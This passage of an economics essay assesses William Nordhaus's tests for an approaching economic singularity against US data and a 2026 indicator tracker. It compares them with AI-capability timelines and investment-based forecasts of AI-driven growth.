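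The 0.47 figure comes from data on the whole economy. Nordhaus considered the data on nonfarm business better, and there his regression implies a slower rise of about 0.32 points a year since 2000 (an added rise of 0.42 minus a long-run decline of 0.10). At that pace, the date would be around 2130. Even that may be too early, because his measure of capital income includes depreciation, mineral royalties and some labour income, and he thought it probably overstated the rise. The 80% threshold also applies to information capital alone, which earned only about 4% of income in 2013.

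The pass on the capital-share test may also mean little, because the US data differ from Nordhaus's simulation. In the simulation, capital's share of income rises while wage and output growth speed up, but in the data he used, it rose after 2000 while wage and productivity growth slowed. Higher rents or profit margins could produce that pattern without any contribution from computers.

### Do buyers favour what gets cheaper?

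For the demand-side test, Nordhaus examined whether consumers spend a growing share of their money on goods whose prices are falling. He compared changes in share of spending with changes in relative price for up to 90 categories of US consumer spending, from housing to food. Pooling all periods since 1929, he found that when a good's relative price fell by 10%, its share of spending fell by about 2%. People bought more of the good, but not enough to offset its lower price.

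The result depends heavily on older data. The relationship was strongest between 1948 and 1969. Between 1990 and 2013 it reversed, and goods that got cheaper slightly gained share, but that estimate was imprecise enough to be consistent with no relationship. Over roughly the same period, three of six information-technology categories gained share as they got cheaper, including information equipment and internet services. The other three lost share, including video and photographic equipment.

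Nordhaus estimated that shifts in spending had changed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. In his example, computers start at 2.0% of spending, get 10% cheaper every year and have an elasticity of 1.25. After a decade, their share has risen to 2.6%, which adds 0.06 percentage points to annual growth.

### The capital-output ratio

The Stanford lab dropped this test because it thinks that the ratio could move in either direction. The model shows why. The capital stock grows at g(K) = s(Y/K) − δ, where s is the saving rate and δ is depreciation. Rearranging gives

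K/Y = s/[g(K) + δ]

As long as people save a constant fraction of their income, faster capital growth means a lower ratio of capital to output. With saving of 20% and depreciation of 5%, capital that grows 3% a year is worth 2.5 years of output, while capital that grows 20% a year is worth 0.8 years.

Nordhaus predicted a rising ratio because he was thinking of effective capital, AK. From the model's growth equation,

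g(AK/Y) = (1 − α)[h + g(K) − n]

The ratio of effective capital to output rises as long as effective capital grows faster than the workforce. Its growth fades to zero as capital's share α approaches one, because output then approaches cAK and the ratio approaches its ceiling of 1/c. The plain ratio of capital to output can fall the whole time.

The BEA adjusts its capital figures for quality, so Nordhaus's data were at least meant to measure effective capital. But if the adjustments miss much of the improvement in computers, the measured ratio will behave more like the plain ratio, and an economy close to the singularity could fail the test.

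Information capital was also too small to raise the overall capital-output ratio. Information processing equipment grew 3.9% a year faster than output between 2000 and 2012, down from 6.4% between 1960 and 1990. Because the equipment made up only about 4% of the capital stock, this added less than 0.2 percentage points a year to the overall ratio's growth, and the ratio still fell.

### The two replacement tests

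The model's outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, so it is an obvious thing to test, but it is very hard to estimate. Capital's share of income has risen along with capital per worker, either because capital replaces labour easily or because technology has steadily shifted in capital's favour for some other reason. Nordhaus estimated an elasticity of 1.08 for 1948–2014 when he ruled out a steady shift and 0.66 when he allowed for one. The earlier estimates he cited also varied, from 0.7 for manufacturing to about 1.25, the value he used in his simulation.

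Nordhaus also made a rougher estimate of how readily information equipment replaces other kinds of capital. The estimate fell from 1.70 in 1965–89 to 1.03 in 1989–2000 and 0.71 in 2000–15. The estimate for software stayed above one, at 1.25, in the last period. The equipment figure is evidence against an approaching singularity, but it predates the recent recovery in information equipment's share of business equipment.

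The other new test checks whether official statistics miss a productivity boom. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that they did, because nobody had a good way to measure what Silicon Valley was producing. Nordhaus replied that businesses make 77% of IT purchases. If statisticians underestimate how much an airline's software has improved, the airline will seem to produce more from the same inputs, and the statistics will count the missed improvement as productivity growth in air transport.

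He found no general acceleration of that kind. Between 1987 and 2014, productivity grew 7.6% a year in computer and electronics manufacturing and 2.7% in air transport, the second-fastest industry. Productivity growth did speed up in some industries after 2000, but these included oil and gas extraction as well as data processing. The argument is less convincing for equipment than for services, because a server bought as an investment counts directly in GDP. If the statistics miss its improvement, they understate output too.

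That leaves what consumers buy, which Nordhaus put at about 2.5% of GDP. He concluded that if official figures understate productivity growth for these products by 10% a year, they would understate growth in the whole economy by 0.025% a year. But 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%, ten times as much. The error appears in both the working paper and the 2017 revision.

Nordhaus wrote that his figure "hardly makes a dent" in the productivity slowdown. The correct figure is fairly large, a quarter of the 1.0% annual growth he measured for 2000–14. It still doesn't support a singularity, because correcting a constant error raises growth by the same amount every year, so the error cannot hide an acceleration. He also meant the 10% as an upper limit.

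### The tracker's tally

In May 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no evidence of a transformation in seven of its 12 indicators, mild evidence in three and strong evidence in two. By July, real interest rates had moved from no evidence to mild evidence, leaving six indicators with none, four with mild and two with strong. The lab found no decisive evidence in either month.

Information capital accounts for one of the strong ratings and two of the mild ones. The other strong rating went to capital's share of income, and the other mild ratings went to real interest rates and electricity generation. Growth in output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and energy use all received neutral ratings, as did two measures of the share of a product's price that goes to owners of capital along its supply chain.

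If nothing had changed since 2010, two or three of the 12 indicators would probably still have counted as mild or strong evidence by chance. Six did, but several of the indicators overlap, and merely continuing an old trend can count as evidence. So far the make-up of the economy has changed, but growth has not picked up.

### Would a singularity show up in advance?

In the introduction to the published paper, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces, Nordhaus wrote that the tests "can give early warning signs". In the 2017 revision, he expected the decline of labour to "flash warning signals" early enough for people to plan for it.

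One online critic of Nordhaus replied that the effect people worry about begins only after AI crosses a threshold, so it is "almost by definition invisible in present data". Another didn't expect trends outside AI to be very informative.

The tests work well if the world resembles Nordhaus's model, where technology improves at a constant rate and capital's share climbs for decades before growth takes off. The critics imagine a world where the rate of improvement suddenly jumps. Nordhaus's equations can also give a rough idea of how much warning there would be in that case.

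If information capital earns 5% of income and its productivity goes from improving by 10% a year to doubling every year, its contribution to growth immediately jumps from half a percentage point to about 3.5 points. With an elasticity of 1.25 and ordinary rates of saving and depreciation, economic growth passes 20% after about 12 years. By then information capital earns only about a quarter of income, so anyone waiting for the 80% threshold would miss the acceleration. With an elasticity of three, growth passes 20% after about four years.

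In this scenario, productivity growth gives the first signal. The productivity figures for the third quarter of 2026 came out five weeks after the quarter ended, whereas the latest figures for the capital stock can be more than a year old. As the critics say, nothing in the accounts would reveal the jump before it happened. But several years could pass between the jump and 20% growth, and Nordhaus's tests could be useful then.

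In *Failed Singularity Model*, Robin Hanson counted four of the working paper's six predictions as wrong and added that the best estimates put the elasticity below one. But he thought the model "sets a good standard for future efforts", and asked whether anyone could find a simple model that fits the data better.

In an online discussion of the published paper, one commenter said that economic arguments of this kind would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50% but still leave a meaningful chance of one soon. Another thought that Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data and a very opinionated model. A third wasn't sure how likely Nordhaus considered a singularity this century. That is a gap, because "more than a century at the current trend" doesn't include an estimate of how likely the trend is to continue.

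### Forecasts from AI capabilities

People who forecast from what AI systems can do get far earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In the previous forecast by their group, the AI Futures Project, less than three months earlier, the most bullish member gave a 50% chance of reaching the first milestone before 2029.

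Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because of an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

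A speed-up of that size would not, on its own, bring Nordhaus's date close to 2027. If his 10% annual improvement in capital rose permanently to 17%, information capital's share of income would grow by 3.4% a year instead of 2%, and would take about 80 years instead of 140 to go from 5% to 80%. The early forecasts depend on the speed-up increasing as AI does more of the research, whereas Nordhaus assumes a constant rate of improvement.

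The forecasts are also about a different event. AI could be able to do all white-collar work well before firms reorganise around it, and growth of 20% a year would also need a great deal of physical production. We would therefore expect ordinary economic data in 2026 whether Lifland and colleagues are right or wrong. But if they are right and firms adopt the technology quickly, productivity growth should leave its usual range within a few years, so it would be a good test of their view.

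### Forecasts from investment

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculate how large an increase in AI's productivity would justify what companies are spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and are expected to invest about $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. Spending on that scale would lose money unless AI had become much more productive.

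In its model, the amount of capital a firm wants is proportional to the firm's productivity. If AI capital loses a quarter of its value each year and the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced those losses, the original stock was $155 billion ÷ 0.25, or $620 billion. Spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2.45 trillion. After depreciation, that is enough to build and maintain a stock 2.7 times as large as the original, which implies that AI-sector productivity has risen 2.7-fold.

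In the study, a second boom of the same size then has a 50% chance of arriving in 2029, and another has a 50% chance of arriving in 2030. AI adds 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030 if neither arrives, and 58 points if both do (the study's "singularity" scenario). Most of the 58 points would come at the end of the decade, so growth might pass Nordhaus's 20% threshold in a single year.

Wachter and Wachter got the 25% chance of two more booms by assuming a 50% chance for each year. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty, not because the investment data implied it. The 2.7 does come from the data, but it measures what managers believe, and they could be wrong, as telecoms companies were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Managers may also be overspending because each hopes to win the same market.

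The model also treats the output of AI and of the rest of the economy as the same good, so AI output never gets cheaper relative to everything else, however much AI produces. Nordhaus's demand-side test addresses this assumption, and his results give little reason to make it. If additional AI output lowers its price faster than people buy more of it, a 2.7-fold rise in productivity adds much less to GDP.

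Wachter and Wachter also give a reason not to rely on interest rates for early warning. In their model, investors who expect long-run growth of about 7% a year raise the risk-free rate by only about half a percentage point, because uncertainty about the boom makes safe assets more attractive. Nordhaus even expected real interest rates to fall to zero as growth accelerated, although his own model implies that they would rise, because output per unit of capital rises without limit and the return on capital rises with it.
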